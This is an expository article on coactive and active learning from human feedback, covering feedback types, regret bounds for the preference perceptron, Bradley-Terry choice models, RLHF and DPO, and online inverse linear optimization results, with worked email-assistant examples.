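# Coactive and active learning from human feedback

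## What can a user tell a learning system, and how is learning measured?

Coactive learning and active learning are two branches of machine learning in which a system finds out what people want by interacting with them. In coactive learning, the system produces something, such as a ranked list of search results, and the user replies with a somewhat better version. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proposed this model in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* and tried it on web search and film recommendation. In active learning, the system chooses which examples a person should label or which pairs of outputs a person should compare. Both branches attract interest because collecting people's answers takes time or money, and few people could write down a full account of their own preferences.

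### The answers a user can give

A user asks an email-drafting assistant to "tell Dana the meeting moves to Thursday". The assistant returns a draft, and the user can respond in at least five ways. She can write out her ideal email. She can score the draft, say 6 out of 10, or just label it acceptable or not. If the assistant offers two drafts, she can pick one. Or she can fix a sentence and press send, as she would probably have done anyway.

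The ideal email would give the system the most information, but asking the user to write it defeats the purpose of having an assistant. Users could score drafts instead, but people find it hard to use a numerical scale consistently, which is one reason *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) does without scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that picking the better of two drafts is often much easier than writing a good one. Someone usually has to pay for those choices, whereas light edits cost nothing extra. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) stresses that users edit because they need the email themselves, and on that basis assumes that the edits are of reasonable quality. Researchers call such feedback, which a system infers from what users do anyway, implicit feedback.

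A learner can convert several of these kinds of feedback into the same form. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of feedback to train models that predict how good a behaviour is. For ratings, they fitted the model's predictions to the numbers. They converted comparisons, corrections and demonstrations into statements that one behaviour is better than another, pairing each demonstration of ideal behaviour with random behaviour as the worse option. No kind of feedback worked best in all ten simulated control and driving tasks. Statements about general features of good behaviour did best overall, but demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. All of the feedback was synthetic, so the comparison doesn't account for how hard each kind is for a person to give.

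### Context, output and utility

The context, x, is the information available to the learner when it must act. For the email assistant, this is the typed instruction and perhaps the open document and the user's calendar. The output, y, is the draft. Utility, U(x, y), is how good that draft is for this user in this context. The learner never receives a numerical value for utility, and the user need not know one either.

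To learn anything about utility from a handful of answers, the learner needs some assumption about its shape. The usual one starts from a feature map, a known function phi that turns a context and an output into a list of numbers. Utility is then a weighted sum of those numbers:

U(x, y) = w*·phi(x, y)

The learner knows phi and must learn the weights w*. Suppose phi records three things about a draft: whether the tone suits the recipient (1 or 0), whether the new meeting time appears (1 or 0), and the length in hundreds of words. If the user's weights for these are 1, 2 and −0.5, a 200-word draft with the right tone and the new time has utility 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. The same draft in the wrong tone has utility 1. Phi needs the context as well as the output because a greeting that suits a client may be absurd in a note to a friend.

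A modern language model's internal representation of the prompt and response can serve as the features, so nobody writes them by hand. Liu and colleagues list the representation's size as 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. With features this rich, a weighted sum is less restrictive than it sounds, but it still fails if the user cares about something that no combination of the features captures.

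### Who chooses the second option

Shivaswamy and Joachims compare coactive learning with three older models of learning in rounds. Researchers call the options "arms", after the levers of slot machines, which are also the source of the word "bandit". The last column below applies each model to the email assistant.

| Model | What the learner picks | What it observes | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
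| Bandits | One option | A numerical reward for that option | The user scores the draft |
| Experts | One option | Numerical rewards for all options | The user scores every draft the assistant could have written |
| Dueling bandits | Two options | Which of the two is better | The user picks between two drafts |
| Coactive learning | One option | Another option that is better | The user edits the draft |

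The expert model doesn't work for email because nobody can score every possible draft. The last two rows both end with a pair of drafts and a judgment about which is better, but they differ in who supplied the second draft.

With dueling feedback, the learner chooses both options the user compares. It can therefore test whatever it is unsure of, for instance by offering two drafts that differ only in tone. But the user can only rank the options she is offered. If both drafts leave out the meeting time, her choice gives no information about how much she minds the omission.

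In coactive feedback, the user supplies the second option. Shivaswamy and Joachims describe her as searching a limited set of alternatives, which she may assemble by browsing or rephrasing a query, and returning the best one she finds, which need not be the best that exists. In their film example, the service recommends film A and the user rents film B, although she might have preferred a third film had she come across it. The learner does not control what it finds out, but it receives improvements that it might never have generated. In ordinary preference data, both responses typically come from the same language model, whereas in edit data one comes from the model and the other from a person reacting to it. Misra and colleagues report that this statistical difference affects both the theory and the results in practice.

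### Two yardsticks

Regret measures what the user loses while the system is still learning. In each round it is the utility of the best possible output minus the utility of the one presented. Over T rounds the average regret is

(1/T) × the sum over t = 1, …, T of [U(x_t, best output) − U(x_t, y_t)]

In the example above, suppose the best feasible email has the right tone, gives the time and takes 100 words, for a utility of 2.5. If the assistant presents the 200-word draft in the wrong tone (utility 1), its regret is 1.5. If the user cuts that draft to 100 words, utility rises to 1.5, which closes a third of the gap between the draft and the best email. Feedback that closes at least a fraction alpha of this gap is called alpha-informative. An assistant with a regret of 1.5 on each of its first ten emails and zero on the next ninety has a total regret of 15 and an average of 0.15. Theorists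 want the average to shrink towards zero as T grows.

The learner cannot compute its own regret because the user's utility is hidden. Researchers can compute it by simulating the user or having independent judges grade the outputs. A deployed system needs a substitute measure, such as how much text users change in each draft.

Label complexity is the number of queries, each a request for one label or one comparison, that a learner needs before it is good enough. Under the standard definition, which Zhu (2023) gives in *Interactive Machine Learning*, a learner is good enough if, with probability at least 1 − delta, it finds a rule whose error rate is at most epsilon above that of the best candidate rule. For an assistant that screens drafts as acceptable or not, one might count the labels needed to find, with 95% confidence, a rule whose error rate is within 2 percentage points of the best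 available. The baseline is passive learning, in which people label examples drawn at random.

Regret is the right measure when every output goes to someone who needs it, as in search, recommendation or a deployed writing assistant. Label complexity suits a project with a separate teaching phase, where the answers are the main expense. Zhu's example is ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled images that took 48,940 annotators more than two years.

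Learning quickly and keeping regret low can conflict. To learn faster, an assistant might send a stiff, formal draft to a friend of the user to see what happens, which could save queries but would add regret. An assistant with no regret may also still have the wrong weights, as long as its errors never change which draft ranks first.

### How often people pick the better draft

So far the user has always chosen correctly. Real users are tired, hurried or nearly indifferent, and a learner needs some account of how often they choose the worse output. Most work on language models uses the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It makes the chance of choosing y over y′ depend only on the difference in utility:

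P(user prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(x, y) − U(x, y′)]))

At a difference of 0, the user is equally likely to choose either output. The chance of choosing the better one rises to 73% at a difference of 1, 88% at 2, and 95% at 3. The two 200-word drafts above, which differ only in tone, have a difference of 1.

Under the model, people rarely pick the worse draft when the two differ greatly in utility and often do when they are similar, which seems roughly right. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the model a useful approximation of human preferences. People also vary in how reliably they choose, so some researchers multiply the utility difference by a reliability factor for each person. At a difference of 1, someone with a factor of 2 picks the better draft 88% of the time, while someone with a factor of 0.5 does so only 62% of the time.

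Because the formula uses only differences in utility, adding 10 to the utility of every draft would not change the chance of any choice. Comparisons can therefore show that one draft is better than another, but the learner needs a label or a score to tell whether either was fit to send. When utility is a weighted sum of features, the chance of each choice depends on the weights times the difference between the two drafts' features, so estimating w* from comparisons becomes logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

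### Doubt that data removes, and randomness that stays

A learner's prediction of the user's next answer can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from imprecise estimates of the user's weights, and more answers will reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the user's choices. If the user picks the worse draft 27% of the time, this uncertainty remains even when the weights are known exactly, so more answers can't remove it.

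The same prediction can come from either kind of uncertainty. Suppose the assistant gives each of two drafts a 50% chance of being picked. In one case, it has established that the user is indifferent. In the other, it gives equal weight to two theories, one in which she picks the first draft 95% of the time and one in which she picks it 5% of the time. Total uncertainty is one bit in both cases. In the first case, all of it is aleatoric. In the second, about 0.71 bits are uncertainty about which theory is true, and the other 0.29 would remain even if that were settled. Asking the user is worthwhile only in the second case, so many rules for choosing queries try to distinguish the two.

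How much uncertainty counts as each kind depends on the assumed model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of learned utilities, makes the common assumption that utility is a fixed function and only the user's choice is random. Some other work lets the utility fluctuate too, which flattens the Bradley-Terry curve towards 50%.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains after any amount of data from the usual source but disappears with a single observation from another source. If the assistant has only drafted emails to colleagues, and the user's taste there reveals nothing about how she writes to friends, ten thousand more emails to colleagues would not help, but one email to a friend might resolve the uncertainty. If only one email in a thousand is to a friend, the assistant needs on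 the order of a thousand emails before it learns much about how she writes to friends. This is a good argument for letting a learner choose its questions, provided that it can reach the right source.

### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of human comparisons. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between outputs and fit a reward model so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives those choices a high probability. The reward model is usually a language model altered to return a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point, because the reward model only estimates utility and optimizing hard against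 it will produce outputs that it mistakenly scores highly. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same goal as RLHF but doesn't use a separate reward model. For the best model under the RLHF objective, an output's reward equals a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the output's probability under that model divided by its probability under the starting model. The prompt term cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model itself to make the recorded choices likely. DPO is much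 simpler to run, but it still assumes a single utility behind the choices and the Bradley-Terry link between utility and choice. Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model can be better when comparisons are scarce or those assumptions are in doubt.

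## How can a system learn from small improvements alone?

*Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2011) stated the central learning rule of coactive learning and proved that it works, before the name "coactive learning" was in use. Shivaswamy and Joachims then built the coactive model around this rule in their 2012 and 2015 papers.

### A user with limited patience

In round t the learner presents an output y_t for the context x_t, and the user replies with a version she likes better, ȳ_t. The next round brings a new context, which may be unlike any before it. The learner and the user share the goal of good outputs. The user knows what she likes but cannot search through every possible email, while the learner can, at least in principle, but isn't given her preferences.

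Shivaswamy and Joachims call this user boundedly rational because she improves the draft only as far as her effort allows. In their model, she does not have to produce the best possible draft.

*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) models an expert who improves a solution through a series of small operations and stops when no operation would add at least kappa to its utility. The number of operations measures the expert's effort. In one experiment, a simulated expert corrected round trips through 20 points. The expert could remove two links and reconnect the path, but did so only if the change raised the trip's utility by at least 0.1.

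Even a small improvement can be hard for a user to make when the output is large. In *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation*, Dragone, Kumar and colleagues (2017) consider travel plans and building layouts, which can have dozens of interlocking parts. They cite an experiment in which people gave uninformative answers when they had too much to work out, even though the task was a logic puzzle with only three variables. They propose showing the user one part, such as a single day of a trip, and asking her to improve it while the rest stays fixed. This gives a weaker guarantee, which is that the user cannot improve the final plan by changing only one part.

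Sometimes an improvement is hard to construct. A traveller can easily say which of two itineraries she prefers, but if she changes one connection, the others may no longer work. For such tightly constrained problems, *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2017) recommends asking users to choose between options instead of editing one. Coactive learning suits outputs that people can easily edit, such as text and rankings.

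### How much better must an edit be?

An edit that is merely better is too weak a basis for a guarantee, because the improvement could be vanishingly small. The guarantee therefore rests on alpha, the share of the utility gap that an edit must close. Write y*_t for the best possible output in round t. Feedback is strictly alpha-informative if, in every round,

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ alpha × [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)]

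for some fixed alpha above 0 and no greater than 1. At alpha = 1 the user always supplies the best output. A terrible draft needs a bigger improvement than a decent one, which seems fair, since terrible drafts are easier to improve.

No real user meets this condition every time. The slack, xi_t, records by how much she misses it:

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ alpha × [U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)] − xi_t

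The 200-word email in the wrong tone had a utility of 1, and the best email had 2.5. The gap is 1.5, so at alpha = 0.5 an edit should gain 0.75. If the user cuts the email to 100 words, utility rises by 0.5 and the slack is 0.25. If she sends the draft unchanged, the slack is 0.75. If she cuts it to 100 words but accidentally deletes the new meeting time, utility drops to −0.5 and the slack is 2.25.

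Any behaviour fits this definition if the slack is large enough, so the definition alone doesn't restrict what users do. The size of the slacks is what matters. The 2012 paper doesn't allow negative slack, but the 2015 paper does, so a good edit can make up for a lapse. Suppose ten drafts have the same gap, and the user closes 80% of it nine times but sends the tenth draft unread. At alpha = 0.72, she exceeds the requirement nine times by 8% of the gap and misses it once by 72%, so the total slack is zero.

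Another version of the definition covers users whose replies are partly random. Feedback is expected alpha-informative if the user's average gain, over the replies she might give to that draft in that context, meets the requirement. With a gap of 1.5, a user who gains 1 three times out of four and loses 1 the fourth time gains 0.5 on average. Her feedback is expected alpha-informative with an alpha of one third, although a quarter of her edits make the email worse. Errors that always lean the same way don't average out, and *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) reports that the basic algorithms can be unstable when feedback has significant bias and noise.

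### The preference perceptron

The basic algorithm is a relative of the perceptron, a method from the 1950s that learns to classify examples by shifting its weights after each mistake. It has five lines:

1. Set all the weights w to zero.
2. Read the context x_t.
3. Present the output y_t with the highest score, w·phi(x_t, y).
4. Receive the user's version, ȳ_t.
5. Add phi(x_t, ȳ_t) − phi(x_t, y_t) to w, and go back to line 2.

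Line 5 raises the weights of features that the user added and lowers the weights of features that she removed. If she changed nothing, the weights stay the same. Unlike an ordinary perceptron, which needs the correct answer to make this update, this one needs only an answer better than the one it gave.

Alpha does not appear in the algorithm's five lines. It is used to analyse the algorithm, so nobody has to estimate how diligent the users are before running the system. The algorithm also has no step size to tune and does not require the number of rounds in advance.

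For search results, the system can find the best possible output in line 3 by scoring each page and sorting, without comparing every possible ranking. In a simulation on search data from Yahoo, Shivaswamy and Joachims compared the perceptron with a ranking support vector machine, a standard method that they retrained whenever the data had grown by 10%. The perceptron had lower regret over most of the run and took about 30 minutes, while the support vector machine took about 20 hours.

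For example, suppose the email assistant has the same three drafts to choose from in every round, and Phi scores each draft on warmth and completeness. Draft A (1, 0) is warm but leaves out the details, draft B (0.7, 0.7) is fairly good on both, and draft C (0, 1) is complete but curt. The user's true weights are (0.6, 0.8), so the utilities are 0.6 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.8 for C.

| Round | Weights | Scores of A, B, C | Draft shown | User's version | Regret |
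|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | A | C | 0.38 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1, 0, 1 | C | B | 0.18 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.7) | −0.3, 0.28, 0.7 | C | B | 0.18 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4, 0.56, 0.4 | B | no change | 0 |

All three drafts tie in round 1, and the assistant happens to show A. The user's edit adds the missing details but loses the warmth, which closes just over half of the gap. The edit overcorrects the weights, so warmth now counts against a draft. The assistant shows C in round 2, and the user's next edit doesn't correct the weights enough, so the assistant shows C again in round 3. In round 4 it shows B, and the user has nothing to change.

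The final weights wrongly give warmth and completeness equal importance. But B scores highest whenever both weights are positive and neither is more than 7/3 times the other, so a wide range of wrong weights still leads to the right draft. The error could matter with other drafts. Given a choice between (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.8), the assistant would pick the first, which has a utility of 0.54, over the second, which has a utility of 0.64. The user's correction would then change the weights to (−0.5, 1.2), and if the assistant returned to the original three drafts, it would need two more corrections before it showed B again. The weights change this sharply because every edit moves them by the full difference in features.

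### Why the improvements must run out

Despite the lurching, average regret has an upper limit. The short proof compares how long the weight vector can get with how far it must have moved in the direction of the true weights. Let D_t be the difference phi(x_t, ȳ_t) − phi(x_t, y_t), ‖w‖ the length of w, and R the greatest length of any feature vector phi(x, y).

Start with the length. Squaring the update in line 5 gives

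‖w_{t+1}‖² = ‖w_t‖² + 2 w_t·D_t + ‖D_t‖²

The learner presented y_t because it had the highest score under w_t, so ȳ_t cannot score higher, and w_t·D_t is zero or negative. D_t is the difference between two vectors of length at most R, so its squared length is at most 4R². The squared length of the weights therefore grows by at most 4R² per round. After T rounds it is at most 4R²T, so the length is at most 2R√T.

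Next, take the inner product of the final weights with the true weights w*. The final weights are the sum of all the D_t, and D_t·w* is the utility that the user added in round t. So

w_{T+1}·w* = sum over t of [U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, joins the two results:

total improvement by the user ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

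This line carries the whole argument. A user who went on gaining 0.1 per draft would have gained 0.1T in total, and sooner or later 0.1T exceeds any multiple of √T. Her improvements must get smaller or rarer. Neither alpha nor the slack has entered so far. Their only job is to turn improvements into regret: by definition, the total improvement is at least alpha times the total regret, minus the total slack. Dividing by alpha × T gives the bound:

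average regret ≤ (sum of slacks) / (alpha × T) + 2R‖w*‖ / (alpha × √T)

The three edits in the example gained 0.2, 0.18 and 0.18, for a total of 0.56, which equals the inner product of the final weights, (0.4, 0.4), with (0.6, 0.8). The final weights have a length of about 0.57, far below the limit of 2√3, or about 3.46.

The proof makes no assumption about where contexts come from, so they may arrive in any order and never repeat. It doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model either. When users' replies are random, Shivaswamy and Joachims apply the same argument to averages and get the same bound on expected regret.

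### When the learner cannot find its own best output

Choosing the highest-scoring output matters only because it keeps w_t·D_t from being positive. No program can score every possible email, but it is enough for the draft to score at least as high as the user's edited version. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, rely on this weaker condition when they let a language model sample several drafts and show the one that scores best. If the user's edit still scores higher than the draft, the learner already ranked the two versions as she does, so the edit exposes no error.

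Goetschalckx and colleagues have a different solution for cases where the learner finds only a locally best output, one that no single operation would improve by the learner's estimate. They record every intermediate version leading to the expert's final one. The expert's first operation cannot have raised the score the learner assigns, so at least one of these versions scores no higher than the original. The learner uses the last such version as feedback. That version is still a true improvement because each of the expert's operations adds utility.

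The bound can also allow for w_t·D_t sometimes being positive. This happens with a learner that Dragone, Teso and Passerini study, which shows a set of outputs and updates on the user's choice. They let beta be an upper limit on the expected average of w_t·D_t. With a step size of 1, the factor 2R in the bound becomes √(2·beta + 4R²). At R = 1 and beta = 2, the factor rises from 2 to about 2.83, which doubles the number of rounds needed.

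Updating less often also weakens the guarantee on regret. If a company collects k edits before changing the weights, for instance by updating overnight, the part of the regret bound that doesn't depend on slack grows by a factor of √k, because k differences computed under the same weights can all point the same way. With batches of 100, that part is ten times as large. This is the worst case, and in experiments Shivaswamy and Joachims saw batched learning converge substantially faster than the bound suggests.

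### How many rounds does it take?

Suppose R and ‖w*‖ are both 1 and there is no slack. Utilities then lie between −1 and 1, so regret in a round can never exceed 2, and the bound is 2 / (alpha × √T). An average regret of 0.1 is guaranteed after

- 400 rounds at alpha = 1,
- 1,600 rounds at alpha = 0.5,
- 40,000 rounds at alpha = 0.1.

Halving either alpha or the target quadruples the number of rounds needed. For someone who sends ten emails a day, 400 rounds take 40 days and 40,000 take about 11 years. At alpha = 0.1, the bound is uninformative for the first 100 rounds because it stays above 2.

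Learning can be much faster than the bound guarantees. In the Yahoo simulation, the user went down the list until she found five pages that would meet the requirement if placed at the top. Regret was higher at alpha = 0.1 than at alpha = 1, but by much less than a factor of ten. A user who needs to make only a small improvement often makes a much larger one. The film simulation was a harsher test because the user returned the worst film that still met the requirement. Alpha made a bigger difference there, but even at moderate values regret had fallen substantially after a few dozen recommendations.

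Slack is a more serious problem than a low alpha, because more rounds do not remove its part of the bound. With alpha = 0.5 and an average slack of 0.05, the bound on average regret never drops below 0.1. When the user sends a draft unchanged, its slack is alpha times the gap. The bound divides slack by alpha, so the draft contributes its full gap. The learner may therefore settle at whatever level of imperfection the user tolerates. A poor feature map has a similar effect. When Shivaswamy and Joachims generated the feedback from human relevance ratings, which no weighted sum of their features could reproduce, regret levelled off above zero.

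The bound holds for every alpha at once, so the best guarantee comes from the alpha that gives the lowest limit. A larger alpha lowers the limit by dividing by a larger number, but it also creates more slack, which raises the limit.

The same proof gives an upper bound on the user's work. If each of her operations improves the draft by at least kappa, the total improvement is at least kappa times the number of operations. Goetschalckx and colleagues conclude that the average number of operations per round is at most 2R‖w*‖ / (kappa × √T). With R and ‖w*‖ at 1 and kappa at 0.1, that is at most one operation per draft over 400 rounds and one for every ten drafts over 40,000. A company can count operations, so this may be the more useful bound for a writing assistant.

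No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, but some do under stronger conditions. For a closely related problem, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) proves that total regret stops growing if the user always supplies the best output and the number of features is fixed.

### The user does the exploring

The number of possible outputs does not appear in the bound, so the bound is the same whether the assistant chooses among three drafts or among all emails of up to 200 words. The number of features does not appear either, because the proof uses only lengths and inner products, and Cauchy-Schwarz holds in any number of dimensions. Tucker and colleagues give this as a reason to use coactive feedback for language models, where both numbers are enormous.

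The bound still grows with the number of features if extra features make the feature vectors longer, because that raises R. Suppose there are 100 features that are each 0 or 1, and the user cares about only one of them, with a weight of 1. Utility runs from 0 to 1 and ‖w*‖ is 1, but a draft with every feature present has a feature vector of length 10. At alpha = 1, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 then takes 40,000 rounds, compared with 400 if the vectors had length at most 1.

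Learners that pick both options in a comparison cannot avoid a dependence on the number of features. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) proves that with d features, their total regret over T rounds is at least of order √(dT) in the worst case. By that measure, a learner using the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B needs on the order of 4,096 times as many rounds as a learner with one feature to reach the same average regret. The comparison with coactive learning is not quite fair, because the dueling result allows for random answers, whereas the coactive bound without slack assumes that every edit closes part of the gap.

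Still, a learner that chooses both options has to explore by showing people outputs that may well be bad, whereas the preference perceptron always presents its current best guess. If it overrates a draft, it shows that draft and the user corrects it. It may never show a good draft that it underrates, but the user can write that draft herself or move the assistant towards it. Tucker and colleagues describe this as exploration that the user guides.

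Alpha, the share of the gap that the user's feedback closes, now reflects the difficulty of exploring. If she looks only at versions close to the draft, alpha may shrink as the space of possible emails grows, and the number of rounds needed rises with 1/alpha². If she corrects typos but never reorders paragraphs, an assistant that always puts the main point at the end can keep doing so indefinitely. The bound allows for this because every such draft adds to the slack.

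## When can coactive learning be faster, and what does it need?

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no coactive learner can beat the preference perceptron's rate of 1/√T on every problem, even if the user always replies with the best possible output.

### A fresh feature in every round

Their proof constructs a problem in which past corrections are useless. Suppose the email assistant writes one email to each of T people and chooses only whether to open it with "Dear" or "Hi". Each recipient has a separate feature, which is +1 for "Dear", −1 for "Hi" and 0 in emails to anyone else. The assistant can't infer which greeting the user prefers for a new recipient from her preferences for earlier ones, so whichever greeting it picks, she may prefer the other.

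If every weight has size 1/√T, the weight vector w* has length 1 and each wrong greeting adds 2/√T to the total regret. An assistant that is wrong every time has an average regret of 2/√T, which equals the perceptron's upper bound when R, ‖w*‖ and alpha are all 1. Over 100 emails, its total regret is 20, even though the user corrects every mistake perfectly. Choosing greetings at random would only halve the expected regret.

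This problem needs as many features as rounds. With 100 recipients, the assistant has learned every greeting after 100 emails, and the total stays at 20 no matter how many more it writes. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore left open whether a better algorithm exists when the number of features is fixed.

### Changing the update

Shivaswamy and Joachims show that a coactive learner can replace the perceptron's update with one from online convex optimization, the study of minimizing a sequence of bowl-shaped losses. The table gives their bounds for feedback without slack, where S is the largest absolute value of any single feature and d is the number of features.

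| Update | Upper bound on average regret | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 2R‖w*‖ / (alpha × √T) | Grows with the length of the feature vectors |
| Perceptron, every k rounds | √k times as large | Weights are out of date within a batch |
| Multiplicative | S(2 ln d + ½) / (alpha × √T) | True weights are non-negative and sum to 1 |
| Convex losses | Order 1 / (alpha × √T) | Good edits cannot make up for bad ones |
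| Second-order, strongly convex losses | Order d log(T) / (alpha × T) | Grows in proportion to the number of features |

The multiplicative update starts with equal weights. After each edit, it multiplies each feature's weight by an exponential factor, which is above 1 if the edit raised that feature and below 1 if the edit lowered it. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The weight of a feature that matters can quickly become much larger than the others. To allow negative weights, the learner adds a copy of each feature with its sign reversed.

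The multiplicative update helps most when the user cares about few features. In the earlier example with 100 features, only one of which mattered to her, the perceptron needs 40,000 rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.1, while the multiplicative update needs about 9,400. With 10,000 features, the perceptron needs 4 million rounds and the multiplicative update about 36,000. But if the user gives each of 100 features a weight of 0.01, the perceptron needs only 400 rounds because her weight vector is much shorter, while the multiplicative update still needs about 9,400. In experiments on web search and films, Shivaswamy and Joachims found multiplicative updates slightly better early on and about equal later. They used a step size that shrank over time, for which they had no proof.

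The version for convex losses covers cases where harm isn't proportional to the utility gap. For example, an email that omits the meeting time may do more than twice the damage of one that is half as far from the best. The learner takes smaller steps over time and keeps its weights within a fixed region. Its regret bound counts only positive slack, so good edits don't offset a lapse. The user in the earlier example, who closed 80% of the gap on nine drafts and sent the tenth unread, had a total slack of zero at alpha = 0.72. Under a convex loss that never rises faster than the utility gap, her unread draft adds 20% of the gap to the bound on average regret.

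A strongly convex loss, such as squared loss, curves upwards at or above some minimum rate. For these losses, the second-order method uses a matrix to track the directions in which past edits have moved the weights. It takes large steps in new directions and small ones in directions it has corrected many times. Average regret then falls as log(T)/T instead of 1/√T.

This theorem doesn't directly cover ordinary regret, because ordinary regret is a linear loss, which has no curvature. But in simulations with strictly alpha-informative feedback, the second-order method's total ordinary regret also grew only logarithmically. The advantage mostly disappeared when Shivaswamy and Joachims made the feedback noisy. On web search the two methods performed nearly identically, and on films the second-order method kept a small lead.

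### When the user shows her best choice

Online inverse linear optimization, a neighbouring field, explains why ordinary regret can fall so fast. Its learner also recommends an option and sees what the user chose instead, but the standard model assumes that the user picks the best option available. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a map service that suggests a route and sees which one the driver takes. Drivers weigh travel time, traffic, distance and the number of turns differently, and the service has to infer those weights.

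Gollapudi and colleagues assume that the user's weight vector and every option's feature vector have length at most 1. An adversary may choose the menu of options in each round, and the learner always sees an option with the highest utility on that menu. They prove that total regret can be kept to order d log T, so average regret falls as d log(T)/T.

Their learner tracks all the weights consistent with the user's choices. It pads this region by a margin of 1/T and recommends the best route for the weights at the padded region's centre of gravity. When the driver takes another route, her choice rules out the weights on one side of a flat cut. A cut through the centre of gravity of any convex region leaves at least 37% of the volume on each side, and cuts that pass close to it leave nearly as much. If the region is wide perpendicular to the cut, the padded volume shrinks by at least a tenth.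 The volume starts at (T + 1)^d times the smallest value it can reach, so it can shrink by a tenth at most about 9.5 × d × ln(T + 1) times. If the region is narrow in that direction, the mistake adds only order d/T to the regret, so T such mistakes add order d in total.

They also prove a limit of order exp(O(d log d)), which does not grow with T. With only ten features, this limit is already in the billions or more, so it is of little practical use.

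Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, match the logarithmic rate at much lower computing cost. They assume that the user's weights lie in a known closed convex set of diameter W, that each menu is closed and bounded with diameter at most K, and that the learner can find the best option for any weights. Let B be an upper limit on the inner product of any difference between two possible weight vectors with any difference between two options. Total regret is then of order

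B × d × ln(W × K × T / (B × d))

Their method is the online Newton step, which is closely related to the second-order method above, and its computation time per round does not grow with T. By their estimate, a straightforward version of the method of Gollapudi and colleagues takes time of order d⁵T³ or more in each round. They also prove that no learner can guarantee a total below B × d/4. The proof uses a new feature in each of the first d rounds, as the greetings example does.

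The online Newton step has to project its weights back into the permitted set after each update, which is slow when there are many features. Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, removes this step. Doubling every weight leaves the recommendation unchanged, so there is no need to limit their size. What remains is a small change to the preference perceptron, whose weights are the sum of the feature differences D_t from all past edits. Sakaue's learner uses

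w = A⁻¹ × (sum of D_t), where A = lambda × I + sum of D_t D_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and lambda is a positive constant. In the earlier example with drafts A, B and C, the perceptron's weights for warmth and completeness were (0.4, 0.4) after three edits, while the user's were (0.6, 0.8). With lambda = 1, Sakaue's learner shows the same drafts and receives the same edits, but ends with weights of about (0.32, 0.39). The ratio of its warmth weight to its completeness weight is 0.82, which is closer to the user's 0.75 than the perceptron's 1 is. Between drafts with features (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.8), it correctly picks the second, while the perceptron wrongly picked the first.

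### Can total regret stop growing?

When average regret is of order d log(T)/T, total regret can still grow slowly without limit. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, proves that the total can stay below a constant multiple of d. The learner takes a weighted vote among many tests, each of which classifies options as good or bad at some level of precision. It drops tests that reject the user's choice and gives more weight to tests that accept that choice but reject the learner's recommendation. The number of tests grows like T raised to a multiple of d, which is far too many to run in general, and the vote doesn't estimate the user's weights.

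*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) achieves regret of the same order with about d² arithmetic operations per round, plus the work of finding the best option. An AI agent system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt, and the researchers verified and extended the proof. The new method also keeps a matrix of past directions, but it adds more to the matrix when the latest direction is already familiar. With a single feature, the squared step sizes then fall like 1/t² instead of 1/t. The sum of 1/t grows like log T, while the sum of 1/t² is finite, so the logarithm drops out of the bound.

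If all vectors have length at most 1, total regret never exceeds about 21d. The proof works whenever the user's choice is at least as good as the learner's, even if it isn't the best one, but the bound then applies to regret measured against her choice. Strictly alpha-informative feedback meets this condition. Dividing by alpha, as in the perceptron's proof, then bounds coactive learning's total regret against the best output by about 21d/alpha. This answers the question that Shivaswamy and Joachims left open, at least for feedback without slack.

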